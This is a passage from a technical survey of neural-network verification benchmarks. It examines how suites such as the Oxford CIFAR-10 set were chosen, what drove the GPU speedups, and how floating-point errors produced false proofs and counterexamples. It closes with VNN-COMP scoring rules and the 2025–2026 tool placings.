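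Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become less reliable deep in the search. An hour allows about 21,000 linear programs on the reduced network but at most about 720 on the larger one, where each takes more than five seconds. BaBSR may therefore have led on the larger network partly because it ran out of time before its scores became less reliable.

### A CIFAR-10 suite built with BaBSR

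In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar used three CIFAR-10 networks, all trained to be provably robust.

| Network | Convolutional layers | ReLUs | Properties | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 (8 and 16 filters) | 3,172 | 1,666 | 1 hour |
| Wide | 2 (16 and 32 filters) | 6,244 | 300 | 2 hours |
| Deep | 4 (8 filters each) | 6,756 | 250 | 2 hours |

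Each property compares the correct label with one randomly chosen wrong label. Lu and Kumar set $\epsilon$ separately for each image. A small $\epsilon$ leaves few ReLUs undecided and makes the proof easy, while a large one makes a counterexample easy to find. They ran a binary search with BaBSR itself, under the time limits in the table, to find the difficult values in between. They kept only values for which BaBSR proved the property or timed out, so the suite tests a verifier's ability to prove properties but not its speed at finding counterexamples.

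The search sets the difficulty relative to BaBSR. Lu and Kumar also sorted the Base properties by BaBSR's solving time into easy (under 800 seconds), medium (800 to 2,400) and hard (over 2,400). The table shows average times in seconds. "Learned" is Lu and Kumar's new branching method, described below.

| Group | BaBSR | MIPplanet | Learned | Learned speedup over BaBSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 545 | 1,499 | 209 | 2.6 |
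| Base, medium | 1,370 | 2,241 | 556 | 2.5 |
| Base, hard | 3,128 | 2,251 | 1,369 | 2.3 |
| Wide | 4,137 | 5,855 | 2,179 | 1.9 |
| Deep | 4,016 | 5,426 | 2,220 | 1.8 |

MIPplanet's average time barely changes between the medium and hard groups, so the "hard" problems are mostly hard for BaBSR. BaBSR is 1.6 times faster than MIPplanet on the medium group and slower on the hard one, but much of that reversal comes from the sorting, because the hard group is defined so that BaBSR's average must exceed 2,400 seconds.

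The selection affects success rates in the opposite direction. BaBSR solved every Wide and Deep property, while MIPplanet timed out on 74% of the Wide properties and 61% of the Deep ones. A suite that kept only properties MIPplanet could solve would have given MIPplanet the perfect score. Lu and Kumar warn that BaBSR's timeout rates on the easy and medium groups are not comparable with those of other methods, but they consider the remaining figures fair.

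A smaller MNIST experiment in the same paper suggests that using BaBSR to choose $\epsilon$ can change how the methods rank. One of its networks has the same architecture as the reduced network in the journal study, where $\epsilon$ was preset and BaBSR did better overall than MIPplanet. With $\epsilon$ chosen by BaBSR, MIPplanet averaged 411 seconds and BaBSR 878. The properties and time limits also differed, so the choice of $\epsilon$ may not be the only cause.

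Lu and Kumar also tested Neurify on 200 MNIST properties that BaBSR had solved within a minute. Neurify timed out on 183 of them when limited to one core and two minutes per property. The gap is large, but testing only properties that BaBSR had solved quickly favors BaBSR.

### Learned branching

Lu and Kumar's main goal was a better way to choose ReLUs. Strong branching, a standard method in optimisation, tries every possible split, computes the resulting bounds and picks the best. It gives small search trees but takes far too long on these networks. Lu and Kumar trained a second neural network to imitate it:

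1. Run strong branching on a selection of about 140 ReLUs in a part of the search, and record how much each split improves the bound.
2. Train a graph neural network, which has one node for each unit of the network being verified, to give high scores to the best splits.
3. During verification, split the ReLU with the highest score.
4. If the bound improves by less than a fifth of the maximum possible, also try BaBSR's choice and keep the better of the two.

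An online version, used for the results in the table, keeps adjusting the graph network when BaBSR's choices turn out better.

The comparison with BaBSR is well controlled because the two verifiers differ only in how they choose ReLUs. The learned method roughly halved both the number of branches and the time on all three networks, although its training data came only from the Base network. Choosing a ReLU took 0.02 to 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 9.6 seconds to solve a linear program, so it added little to the running time. The speedup is larger when measured by geometric means, ranging from 2.4 to 3.7 times depending on the group.

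The choice of properties could have exaggerated the gain, because each $\epsilon$ came from a search with BaBSR's branching rule. But choosing properties this way can't guarantee a gain. When Lu and Kumar tried the method trained on CIFAR-10 on 20 MNIST properties selected with BaBSR, BaBSR was better on all 20, and they had to train a new graph network for MNIST.

The solving times do not include training time. Each of the 23,881 training and validation samples took roughly 200 seconds to generate, which adds up to about 55 days on one core. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend for someone with thousands of similar queries, but not for someone with ten.

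A later hand-designed rule reduced the need for the training. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) uses scores like BaBSR's to shortlist up to two ReLUs per layer, then computes fast bounds for both branches of each. The paper reports that this rule is strongly competitive with learned branching.

### Speedups from graphics processors

The linear programs were now the main bottleneck. Gurobi solves them one after another on a processor core, whereas a GPU is fast at doing the same matrix calculation on many inputs at once.

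*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) kept BaBSR's branching but replaced Gurobi with a method that improves a lower bound step by step. The bound is valid at every step, so the program can stop early. The program processes 200 to 300 parts of the search at a time on one GPU. With a one-hour limit, BaBSR's average time was 4.3 times as long as the new method's on Base, 3.3 times as long on Wide and 7.8 times as long on Deep.

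BaBSR ran on one processor core in this comparison. The paper acknowledges that this may seem unfair, but argues that parallelism is a large part of the new methods' advantage over standard solvers. That argument is fair for the complete system, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the speedup would remain on equal hardware.

The BaBSR averages for the medium and hard groups match those of Lu and Kumar to a thousandth of a second, so the Oxford group almost certainly reused the earlier runs. Lu and Kumar had run 16 queries in parallel and warned that Gurobi takes much longer per query when many cores are busy. The BaBSR baseline might therefore have been faster on an otherwise idle machine.

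Xu, Zhang and colleagues used an even simpler calculation in *Fast and Complete* (2020). Their verifier passes linear bounds through the network, as Fast-Lin does, but adjusts the slope of each undecided ReLU's lower line to tighten the result. This also tightens the ranges of the hidden units, so the final bound can be tighter than that of a linear program with fixed ranges.

This method alone is incomplete, as the smallest TwinStream network illustrates. Suppose the output is max(0, x) − max(0, x), and the property is that it never falls below 0. Splitting both ReLUs gives four cases, including one where the first is off and the second is on. That case is impossible because both have the same input, but the bound calculation doesn't account for this and gives a lower bound of −1 for x between −1 and 1. When the search stops making progress, Xu and colleagues therefore use linear programs,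 which can detect impossible cases.

Xu and colleagues ran the earlier tools themselves on one core of an i7-7700K processor, with a one-hour time limit. Their own program, the Lagrangian one and the learned method also used a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Times are averages in seconds. The last two columns give the speedup of their program over BaBSR, and in the last column it handles one split at a time instead of hundreds.

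| Group | BaBSR | Learned | Lagrangian | Xu and colleagues | Speedup | One split at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 207 | 15.7 | 11.9 | 44 | 5.6 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 | 638 | 51.9 | 42.0 | 32 | 3.7 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 1,255 | 628 | 634 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 1,642 | 511 | 375 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 1,846 | 230 | 81.6 | 35 | 9.9 |

The new BaBSR times are only 3% to 8% below Lu and Kumar's on the Base groups, which suggests that reusing the old times did not distort the Lagrangian comparison much.

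The headline speedup depends on the baseline. In the introduction, it is about 30 times over basic branch and bound with linear programs and up to 3 times over recent complete verifiers, and both figures are consistent with the table. In the conclusion, it is up to 5 times over state-of-the-art verifiers, which matches neither the speedup from the Lagrangian program (at most 2.8 times) nor that from the learned method (up to 23 times).

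Neither BaBSR nor the new program timed out on the easy group, so the averages there show where the time went. The new program explored 2,589 branches on average, compared with 585 for BaBSR, but it took about 5 milliseconds per branch, while BaBSR took 0.9 seconds. BaBSB had beaten Reluplex in the opposite way, by exploring far fewer branches and doing more work on each.

### Separating the algorithm from the hardware

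Core time is not a sound basis for comparing a GPU with a CPU, because their cores are not equivalent. The wall-clock speedup is still useful to someone who owns both, but it is less informative about which algorithm is better, and it doesn't account for unused CPU cores. The i7-7700K has four cores, and BaBSR used one. If four copies of BaBSR ran at once without slowing each other down, the new program's advantage in queries per hour would fall from 44 to 11 times on the easy group, and from 4.5 to 1.1 times on the hard one.

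Xu and colleagues ran two further tests that help separate the causes of the speedup. When they kept the large batches but left the slopes unadjusted, their program was slightly slower than BaBSR on every group, so the GPU alone did not produce the speedup. When they ran the full method on one processor core with no GPU, it was still significantly faster than BaBSR and about level with the learned method. They published the single-core times only as a chart, but this is the best evidence that the algorithm itself was an improvement. Eight cores without a GPU were still far slower than one core with a GPU.

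### What the shared suite left open

Everyone who used the suite had the same trained networks, images, wrong labels and values of $\epsilon$. That removed the differences between queries that had made earlier speedups over Reluplex hard to compare, and made the reused BaBSR times easy to spot and check.

Time limits still varied between papers. Lu and Kumar gave BaBSR two hours on Wide and Deep, and it solved every property. In the Lagrangian study, with a one-hour limit, it timed out on 51% and 54% of the properties. Hardware varied too, and some authors continued to copy results. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) took its ERAN results from a 2020 competition instead of running the tool.

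Developers could also tune their programs to the suite. Lu and Kumar trained their branching method on Base, and Xu and colleagues chose a separate batch size for each network. The suite has only three networks, all trained for robustness on the same image collection, so a good result is weak evidence of how a program would perform on other architectures or on networks with ordinary training.

The suite also became too easy for the newest programs. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), tested on 100 properties per network, solved over 90% of them within 10 seconds.

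## Wrong answers found by comparing verifiers

A running time counts towards a speedup only if the answer is right. Wrong answers often come early, which can make a verifier look faster than it is. A false counterexample ends the search at once, and a bound that is too tight to be valid makes the verifier skip parts of the problem it should have searched.

SAT answers are much easier to check than UNSAT answers. A verifier that answers SAT also outputs an input, and anyone can run that input through the network to see whether it violates the property. An UNSAT answer usually comes with nothing to check. A wrong UNSAT answer is exposed only when another tool finds a real counterexample, so it goes undetected if every other tool also answers UNSAT or times out.

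### Errors in the first common tests

In the Oxford group's November 2017 test, Reluplex answered UNSAT, meaning that the property holds, for three CollisionDetection properties that are false. A false proof is the most serious mistake a verifier can make, but three errors in 500 queries hardly affect an average running time.

On TwinStream, Reluplex returned spurious counterexamples for 16 of the 27 networks with a margin of 0.01 and for one network with a margin of 1. Every TwinStream property is true by construction, so any counterexample must be wrong, and recognising these errors did not require a second tool. Counting the 17 answers as solved would have raised Reluplex's success rate on the 81 properties by 21 percentage points.

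The group also ran into memory faults in Planet, which have since been fixed. Rounding errors are harder to remove, and Katz and colleagues listed guaranteeing correct results with floating-point arithmetic as a future goal for Reluplex.

The 2018 version, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, does not count a property as solved if the verifier returns an invalid counterexample, even if the property is false. This rule affected BlackBox, a new baseline that gives the verification problem directly to Gurobi without using the structure of the network. On CollisionDetection, BlackBox returned several invalid counterexamples, all for false properties, so those SAT answers were correct.

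The three MILP variants that failed on some of the same properties had a similar problem. They use Gurobi to search for any input with an output of zero or less, and Gurobi stops as soon as it finds an output of exactly zero. Because of a tiny numerical error, the network's real output may then be slightly positive. Planet-opt avoids this by minimising until the output is negative. Bunel and colleagues observed no errors from any tool on ACAS.

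### Two networks missing from the ReluVal comparison

Wang and colleagues found false counterexamples on ACAS Xu, which led them to leave two networks out of property 2. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* reports that the property holds on both networks.

That conflicts with the original Reluplex results. Katz and colleagues tested property 2 on 36 networks, including these two, and reported that it held on only one. If Wang and colleagues are right, at least one of the 35 counterexamples in the 2017 table was spurious. The Oxford group may have missed the problem because Reluplex timed out on these networks under its two-hour limit, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this.

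ReluVal's published speedup over Reluplex on property 2 is only 1.05, and it leaves out two networks on which Reluplex gave false answers. How those two are counted can change which program comes out ahead. On the other 34 networks, ReluVal was faster by about 6,200 seconds in total. Counting the false answers as solved would have put Reluplex ahead if ReluVal had needed, on average, over 3,100 seconds more than Reluplex on each of the two. That is possible, since ReluVal averaged about 3,450 seconds on the rest. If each false answer had instead counted as a one-day timeout, and ReluVal had taken its average time on both networks, the speedup would have been about 2.4. Leaving the networks out was reasonable, but it makes the 1.05 weak evidence of which program is faster on property 2.

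### How small errors become wrong answers

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double precision, so almost every calculation rounds its result. One rounding error is tiny, but Katz and colleagues note that verifying a large network can require millions of pivots, the steps in which the simplex method rearranges its equations. Each pivot works on numbers that earlier pivots have rounded.

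Solvers also need tolerances, which let them accept small violations of constraints. Without tolerances, a solver would reject a correct solution because a value that should be exactly 0 came out as 0.000000001. But later layers of the network can amplify these violations. If each layer multiplies an error by 10, an error of 0.000001 in the first hidden layer grows to 0.01 four layers later.

TwinStream is especially sensitive to rounding errors. Its two streams should cancel exactly, but a solver stores them as separate variables, so small errors can make them differ. A difference of 0.01 is enough to produce a false counterexample on the networks with the smallest margin. The false counterexample at a margin of 1 requires an error a hundred times larger, so a fault other than rounding may have caused it.

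Large constants in a MILP encoding cause a similar problem. In the constraint $d \le M\delta$, which limits a ReLU's output $d$, the variable $\delta$ should be 0 when the ReLU is off. By default, Gurobi accepts a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. With $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the solver treats the ReLU as off but allows it to output up to 10. If the output's true upper limit is 9 and the encoding sets $M = 9$, the error is at most 0.00009. Tight constants therefore make the answers more reliable, as well as speeding up the search.

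### Tableau restoration and outward rounding

Reluplex tries to keep rounding errors small by checking for them during the search. Its tableau is the current, rearranged form of the network's equations. After every 5,000 pivots, Reluplex puts its current values back into the original equations and adds up the discrepancies:

$$E = \sum_i \Big|\, v_i - \sum_j T_{ij} v_j \Big|.$$

Here $v_i$ is the stored value of a variable, and the inner sum is the value it should have under the original equations. If $E$ exceeds 0.000001, Reluplex rebuilds the tableau from the original equations using a short series of pivots. The rebuilt tableau contains less error because it results from fewer calculations. According to Katz and colleagues, most of their experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer.

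This check lets through a discrepancy just under the threshold, which later layers may amplify. The restoration, as described, corrects the equations but not the bounds that Reluplex has already derived from them. A bound that is slightly too tight can exclude the only real counterexample and lead to a false UNSAT answer. This could explain the three false proofs on CollisionDetection, although nobody has published a diagnosis.

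ReluVal uses outward rounding instead. Whenever it computes a range, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the stored range always contains the exact one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a unit whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. A program that keeps only seven decimal places would round both ends to 0. If the next layer multiplies by 1,000, the range stays at 0, while the true values are between 0.00001 and 0.00002. Outward rounding would store the range as 0 to 0.0000001 and then compute 0 to 0.0001, which is too wide but contains the true values.

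An undetected rounding error in Reluplex can produce a wrong answer. ReluVal rounds its ranges outward, and the extra width can only make it split more boxes or run out of time. Outward rounding suits ReluVal because it already computes ranges. Reluplex works with individual values in a system of equations, and rounding them up or down would break the equations.

### False proofs from MIPVerify

Tight constants did not fully protect MIPVerify. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find images on which its robustness proofs are false. They trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and then searched as follows:

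1. Take an image that MIPVerify has proved robust and darken it until the proof only just succeeds. Darkening it by a further factor of less than 0.0000001 makes the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the altered image, within the allowed region, that comes closest to getting the wrong label.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to its pixels, keeping those that bring it closer to the wrong label, until the network mislabels it.

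They repeated this for 32 images from each collection, using five routines for computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The table shows how many of the 32 proofs they disproved for each routine.

| Convolution routine | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
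| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

In total, 82 of the 320 cases produced false proofs. The images were deliberately chosen at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so this is not its usual error rate. All five routines use the same weights and would give identical results in exact arithmetic. The Winograd routine is faster but has larger rounding errors, and it mislabelled images in half of its 64 cases. A proof about the exact network therefore may not hold for the program that someone runs.

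Loose bounds give incomplete verifiers some protection against making false claims of robustness. CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier related to Fast-Lin, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claims about those. Jia and Rinard could still make it give a wrong answer by designing a network to do so. One unit in that network is exactly at the threshold for switching on. CROWN calculates that the unit always stays off, but rounding errors in PyTorch can switch it on and change the label.

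Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger region than necessary does not guarantee the claim, since a network can amplify a numerical error by any amount. For example, a proof for changes of up to 0.1 does not guarantee robustness to changes of up to 0.09999. They suggest using MILP solvers that round conservatively, or networks with values spaced so coarsely that rounding can remove all the numerical error. Conservative rounding still depends on how the network computes its outputs, so they ask developers of verifiers that use it to state which implementations their proofs cover.

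### Benchmarks with known answers

Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers (a type of image classifier), and no other entrant found a counterexample. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

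Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a test for such cases by planting counterexamples. For each query, they picked a random altered image and trained the network to mislabel it by a small margin. At the same time, they trained it to label other nearby images correctly, so that an ordinary attack would not find the planted one. They then discarded every query where a stronger attack succeeded or the training had failed to produce a real counterexample.

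The resulting benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also contains ordinary queries, so a developer can't assume that every property is false. A verifier that answers UNSAT for a query with a planted counterexample must be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found bugs this way in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which builds on the work of Xu and colleagues. A verifier that times out on every query would pass the test, so passing is only weak evidence that a tool is correct.

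Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, also has known answers. Its developer generated 50 logical formulas that can be satisfied and 50 that cannot, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) included known answers, the central idea of both benchmarks, in their plans for future scoring.

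### Counterexamples that depend on the computer

Even a counterexample can be difficult to check. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. So they scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the condition by up to 0.000001.

| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
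|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tolerance increased the number of errors because each newly accepted counterexample contradicted any tool that had answered UNSAT. Some of those UNSAT answers may have been right because, as Ladner and colleagues point out, relaxing a condition changes the problem. A property that holds exactly can fail in its relaxed form.

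For 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. A counterexample whose output misses the condition by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Under these rules, they recorded 94 wrong answers for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These totals include SAT answers submitted without a counterexample, so not every wrong answer is a false claim about a network. The organisers eventually want to require a checkable proof with every UNSAT answer, so that checking it wouldn't depend on another tool finding a counterexample.

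### Effects on the early speedups

Among the tools from 2017 to 2020, Reluplex has the best-documented errors in the version that other groups used as a baseline. That version gave false proofs and false counterexamples. These errors probably made Reluplex look faster than it was, so correcting them would tend to increase other tools' speedups over it.

The evidence against MIPVerify comes from images chosen to expose rounding errors, so it has little bearing on the tool's average running times. Marabou's known false proofs date from 2023 and later. nnenum had no wrong answers in the 2025 competition and 58 in 2026, so the errors may come from newer code or the new rules. Neither Marabou's record nor nnenum's shows that the times published in 2019 and 2020 came from wrong answers.

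## Reruns on common hardware since 2019

Most of the early speedup figures came from developers testing their own verifiers. Since 2019, several groups have compared verifiers that other people built, and an annual competition has tested them on equally priced hardware. These comparisons seldom repeat the original measurements, because few include the 2017 and 2018 programs as released. But they show how much a verifier's ranking depends on its implementation and on the choice of networks.

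### Many methods in one language

Even on the same computer, the early verifiers' running times reflect differences in programming language and solver as well as in method. Liu and colleagues tried to remove the difference in language by reimplementing published methods in Julia and comparing them on a shared set of problems. Their survey covers Reluplex, Planet, ReluVal, Neurify, Fast-Lin, MIPVerify and AI2, among others.

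Comparing reimplemented verifiers measures the new versions rather than the originals. Liu and colleagues wrote their versions for teaching and warn that some differ from the published programs. For example, the original DLV verifier is complete, but their version is not.

Even a faithful reimplementation can run much slower or faster than the original. On one ACAS Xu query, for example, NNV took about 150 times as long as nnenum to explore the same paths. If a Julia version of ReluVal ran 20 times faster than a Julia version of Reluplex, that would neither confirm nor refute the published factor of 200. The number of case splits and the tightness of the bounds should carry over better between implementations than running times, because they depend more on the method than on the code.

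Some methods in the survey compute a set that contains every possible output and return "violated" if any part of that set lies outside the acceptable region. On the |x| network, bound propagation gives an output range of 0 to 2, so these methods would return "violated" for the property that the output stays below 1.5, even though the property holds. Liu and colleagues still call such a method sound, because their definition of soundness covers only "holds" answers. A table of solved queries should count these "violated" answers as "unknown" unless the program also produces a real counterexample.

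### Varying the networks systematically

The Oxford group's 2017 verifier came first on ACAS and last on TwinStream, so a ranking from one suite may not apply to another. *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Dong Xu, David Shriver and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with GDVB, a program that takes one query and generates variants that differ in features such as the number of layers and units and the size of the input region.

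Testing every combination of feature values soon takes too many networks. TwinStream needed 81 to cover four features with three values each, while PCAMNIST used fewer networks by changing only one feature at a time. GDVB compromises with a covering array, a smaller set of networks in which every pair of values from different features occurs at least once. Nine networks are enough for four features with three values each.

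A suite built this way makes it harder for a developer to pick, deliberately or not, networks that suit a new verifier. It also lets readers see which feature slows each program down. The starting query still has an influence, since all the variants are derived from it.

### Most verifiers could not run most benchmarks

The choice of benchmarks was narrow partly because verifiers often could not run on a benchmark without changes. In 2021, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *DNNV*, checked which of 13 verifiers could run on which of the 19 benchmarks that their developers had used. They left out 24 of the 247 pairs because the networks used functions other than ReLU that the verifier could not handle. Of the remaining 223 pairs, only 68 (30%) worked without changes.

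File formats caused much of the difficulty with reruns. Katz and colleagues wrote the ACAS Xu properties into Reluplex's source code instead of storing them in separate files, and Neurify's developers did the same with theirs. Anyone who wanted to use these benchmarks with another verifier had to extract the properties and convert the networks. This helps explain why the DNNV survey lists only one paper for 15 of the 19 benchmarks. It lists five for ACAS Xu, more than for any other.

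DNNV, the program that Shriver and colleagues built, does the conversion in several steps:

1. Simplify the network without changing its output, for example by merging two consecutive linear layers into one.
2. Rewrite the property in a form that the verifier accepts. This may produce several queries instead of one.
3. Translate the network and the property into the verifier's own file formats.
4. Run the verifier, and if it answers SAT, run the counterexample through the network to check it.

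With DNNV, 166 of the 223 pairs worked, or 74%. Planet went from 5 benchmarks to 16 and nnenum from 1 to 13.

These percentages are the share of benchmarks that a verifier can start on, not the share of queries it can solve. Planet, for example, can read a large convolutional network after conversion and still time out on every query.

Conversion can also change how long a query takes. To turn a general property into a robustness property, DNNV adds two layers to the end of the network. The first has one ReLU for each inequality that defines a violation, and its outputs are all zero only if the input violates the property. The new query has the same answer but may contain more undecided ReLUs. A verifier that accepts the original property directly would avoid this extra work. The Oxford group's rewriting of max-pooling units for Reluplex had a similar effect.

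### No verifier was best everywhere

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared verifiers on local robustness queries for 79 image classifiers. They used the tools as an outside user would, whereas competition teams adapt theirs to each benchmark. They tested both CPU and GPU verifiers and found that no single verifier was best on all queries.

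A ranking by average time or success rate does not show this kind of result, so König and colleagues also measured each verifier's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that describes how much a member adds to a group. When the group's result is the number of queries that at least one verifier solves, each solved query is worth one point, split equally among the verifiers that solved it.

Suppose verifier A solves queries 1, 2 and 3, B solves 1 and 2, and C solves only 4. A and B split the points for queries 1 and 2, so A gets 2 points in total and B gets 1. C solves half as many queries as B but also gets 1 point, because no other verifier solves query 4. A and C are the best pair for someone who can run two verifiers, because together they solve all four queries.

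In Venus's test on MNIST, Neurify was much faster on the queries that both programs solved, but only Venus solved the rest. Running Neurify for a few seconds and then Venus on the queries Neurify hadn't solved would have been faster than running Venus alone, which a speedup figure doesn't show.

### How the annual competition measures verifiers

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, began in 2020. In the first year, teams ran their own tools on their own machines, so differences in hardware could distort comparisons of their times, as in the early papers. In 2021, the organisers introduced common file formats and began running the tools on rented cloud computers.

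The rules for 2025, described by Kaulen and colleagues, and those for 2026, described by Ladner and colleagues, are nearly the same. Every team chooses one of three cloud machines of equal cost:

| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory (GB) | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 | V100 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 | None |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 | A10G |

Matching machines by price is a sensible way to compare a program on a GPU with one on ordinary processors, because it shows which tool gives more results for the same money. It doesn't show whether the better tool has a better algorithm or just makes better use of a GPU. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the g5 machine.

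Each query has its own time limit, and the limits for a whole suite should total no more than six hours. The competition's ACAS Xu suite has 186 queries, so each gets 116 seconds, about a sixtieth of the Oxford group's two-hour limit. A verifier that needs five minutes per query would solve all 186 under the Oxford limit but none under the competition limit.

The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and subtract it from the tool's other times. The corrected times are shorter than a user's actual wait, and the difference matters a great deal on easy queries.

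A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer costs 150. If a tool gives $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers on a suite, its score there is

$$100 \times \frac{\max(0,\; 10c - 150w)}{P},$$

where $P$ is the highest number of points that any tool earned on that suite. Every suite therefore carries equal weight, whether it has 12 queries or 1,080. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. On a suite of sentence classifiers in 2026, nnenum solved 78% of the queries but scored only 2.9 out of 100 because of 54 penalties.

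Since 2025, the competition has ranked tools by how much they solve within a short time limit, with no extra points for finishing early.

### Who chooses the queries and settings

The competition also has some of the selection problems of the early papers. Competing teams propose many of the suites. In 2025, the winning team, which develops α,β-CROWN, proposed or co-proposed at least seven of the 25. For its suite based on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the team removed the queries that an older and simpler version of its method could prove. This made the suite harder, but it also removed queries that other simple verifiers might have solved.

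A 2026 suite selected its queries by one tool's solving time, as Lu and Kumar had done with BaBSR. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for up to 1,000 seconds each and sorted them by solving time. He then picked 60, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. Because the queries were chosen to be hard for α,β-CROWN, they may be easier or harder for a tool that works differently. α,β-CROWN still solved more of them than any other tool tested, 38 of the 60.

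Teams can tune their tools to each suite, though they have to fix their settings before the organisers publish the final queries. This rule limits tuning on suites that draw new images every year, but not on ACAS Xu, whose networks and properties have been public since 2017. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs without tuning, so its results may be closer to what an ordinary user would get.

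Some suites are also easier than their names suggest. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple in the 2026 competition. It runs an attack to look for counterexamples, then tries to prove the property with bound propagation, and never splits a query. It still correctly answered 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 46%, so the more advanced search methods make a difference only on the rest.

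### Placings in 2025 and 2026

The table gives each tool's main-track placing and the number of ACAS Xu queries it solved. The 2025 placings are those with no numerical tolerance for counterexamples. With a small tolerance, NNV and nnenum swap places.

| Tool | Main method | Place in 2025 (of 7) | Place in 2026 (of 13) | ACAS Xu 2025 (of 186) | ACAS Xu 2026 (of 186) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bound propagation | 1 | 1 | 186 | 186 |
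| Vibecheck | Several combined | – | 2 | – | 186 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 3 | 3 | 185 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search with bounds | 2 | 4 | 186 | 183 |
| NNV | Star sets | 5 | 5 | 110 | 177 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 4 | 6 | 183 | 184 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 6 | 11 | 186 | 183 |

Neither Marabou nor ERAN appears in the results for either year, so these results can't show how they would rank now.

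Kaulen and colleagues in 2025 and Ladner and colleagues in 2026 observed that the leading tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN was developed from the verifier that Xu and colleagues tested on the Oxford suite. For small networks it also uses a MILP encoding like MIPVerify's, with tighter ranges for the hidden units. Because the methods from 2017 to 2020 have partly merged, it is harder to say which of them was best.

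The overall placings are a poor guide to speed on any one family of networks. nnenum fell from sixth to eleventh, but it scored nothing on suites it did not enter or could not handle. On ACAS Xu, it solved every query in 2025 and all but three in 2026. Penalties also affect the placings. NeuralSAT would have come third instead of fourth in 2026 if the organisers had treated its wrong answers as timeouts.

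A tool can change while keeping the same name. NNV solved 110 ACAS Xu queries in 2025 and 177 in 2026, with the same time limit and type of machine. A speedup over NNV measured in 2025 might have largely disappeared a year later.

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's score in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also work on nnenum, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and MILP with a branch-and-bound search on a GPU. Building a competitive implementation used to take a research group years. If that has changed, a group can more easily build strong versions of its own method and a rival's to compare them.

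### How long the ACAS Xu properties take now

Ladner and colleagues published a running time for every query, so readers can add up the times for each property. The queries are numbered rather than named, but the pattern of true and false answers matches the original order of the properties. The match includes the three networks on which property 3 is false, which Katz and colleagues had left out of their test.

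The next table uses the networks from the original Reluplex experiments, plus the four on which Reluplex timed out for property 1. nnenum ran on 64 virtual processors with no graphics card, while PyRAT ran on 32 with an A10G. The columns marked "with start-up" add back the start-up time the organisers subtracted, which was 0.9 seconds per query for nnenum and 7.5 for PyRAT. All times are totals in seconds.

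| Property | Networks | Reluplex, 2017 | nnenum, 2026 | nnenum with start-up | PyRAT, 2026 | PyRAT with start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | >394,517 | 490 | 530 | 73 | 410 |
| 2 | 36 | 82,882 | 164 | 196 | 74 | 344 |
| 3 | 42 | 28,156 | 17 | 55 | 51 | 366 |

Queries that took Reluplex hours now take seconds. For property 1, PyRAT needed between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per network, not counting start-up.

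Dividing these columns would give speedups with all the problems of those in the early papers. Nobody ran Reluplex on the competition's machines, so the baseline is a time copied from a run on a computer that Katz and colleagues never described. Start-up time alone changes the speedup severalfold. On property 3, PyRAT is about 550 times faster than Reluplex if start-up time is excluded and 77 times faster if it is included.

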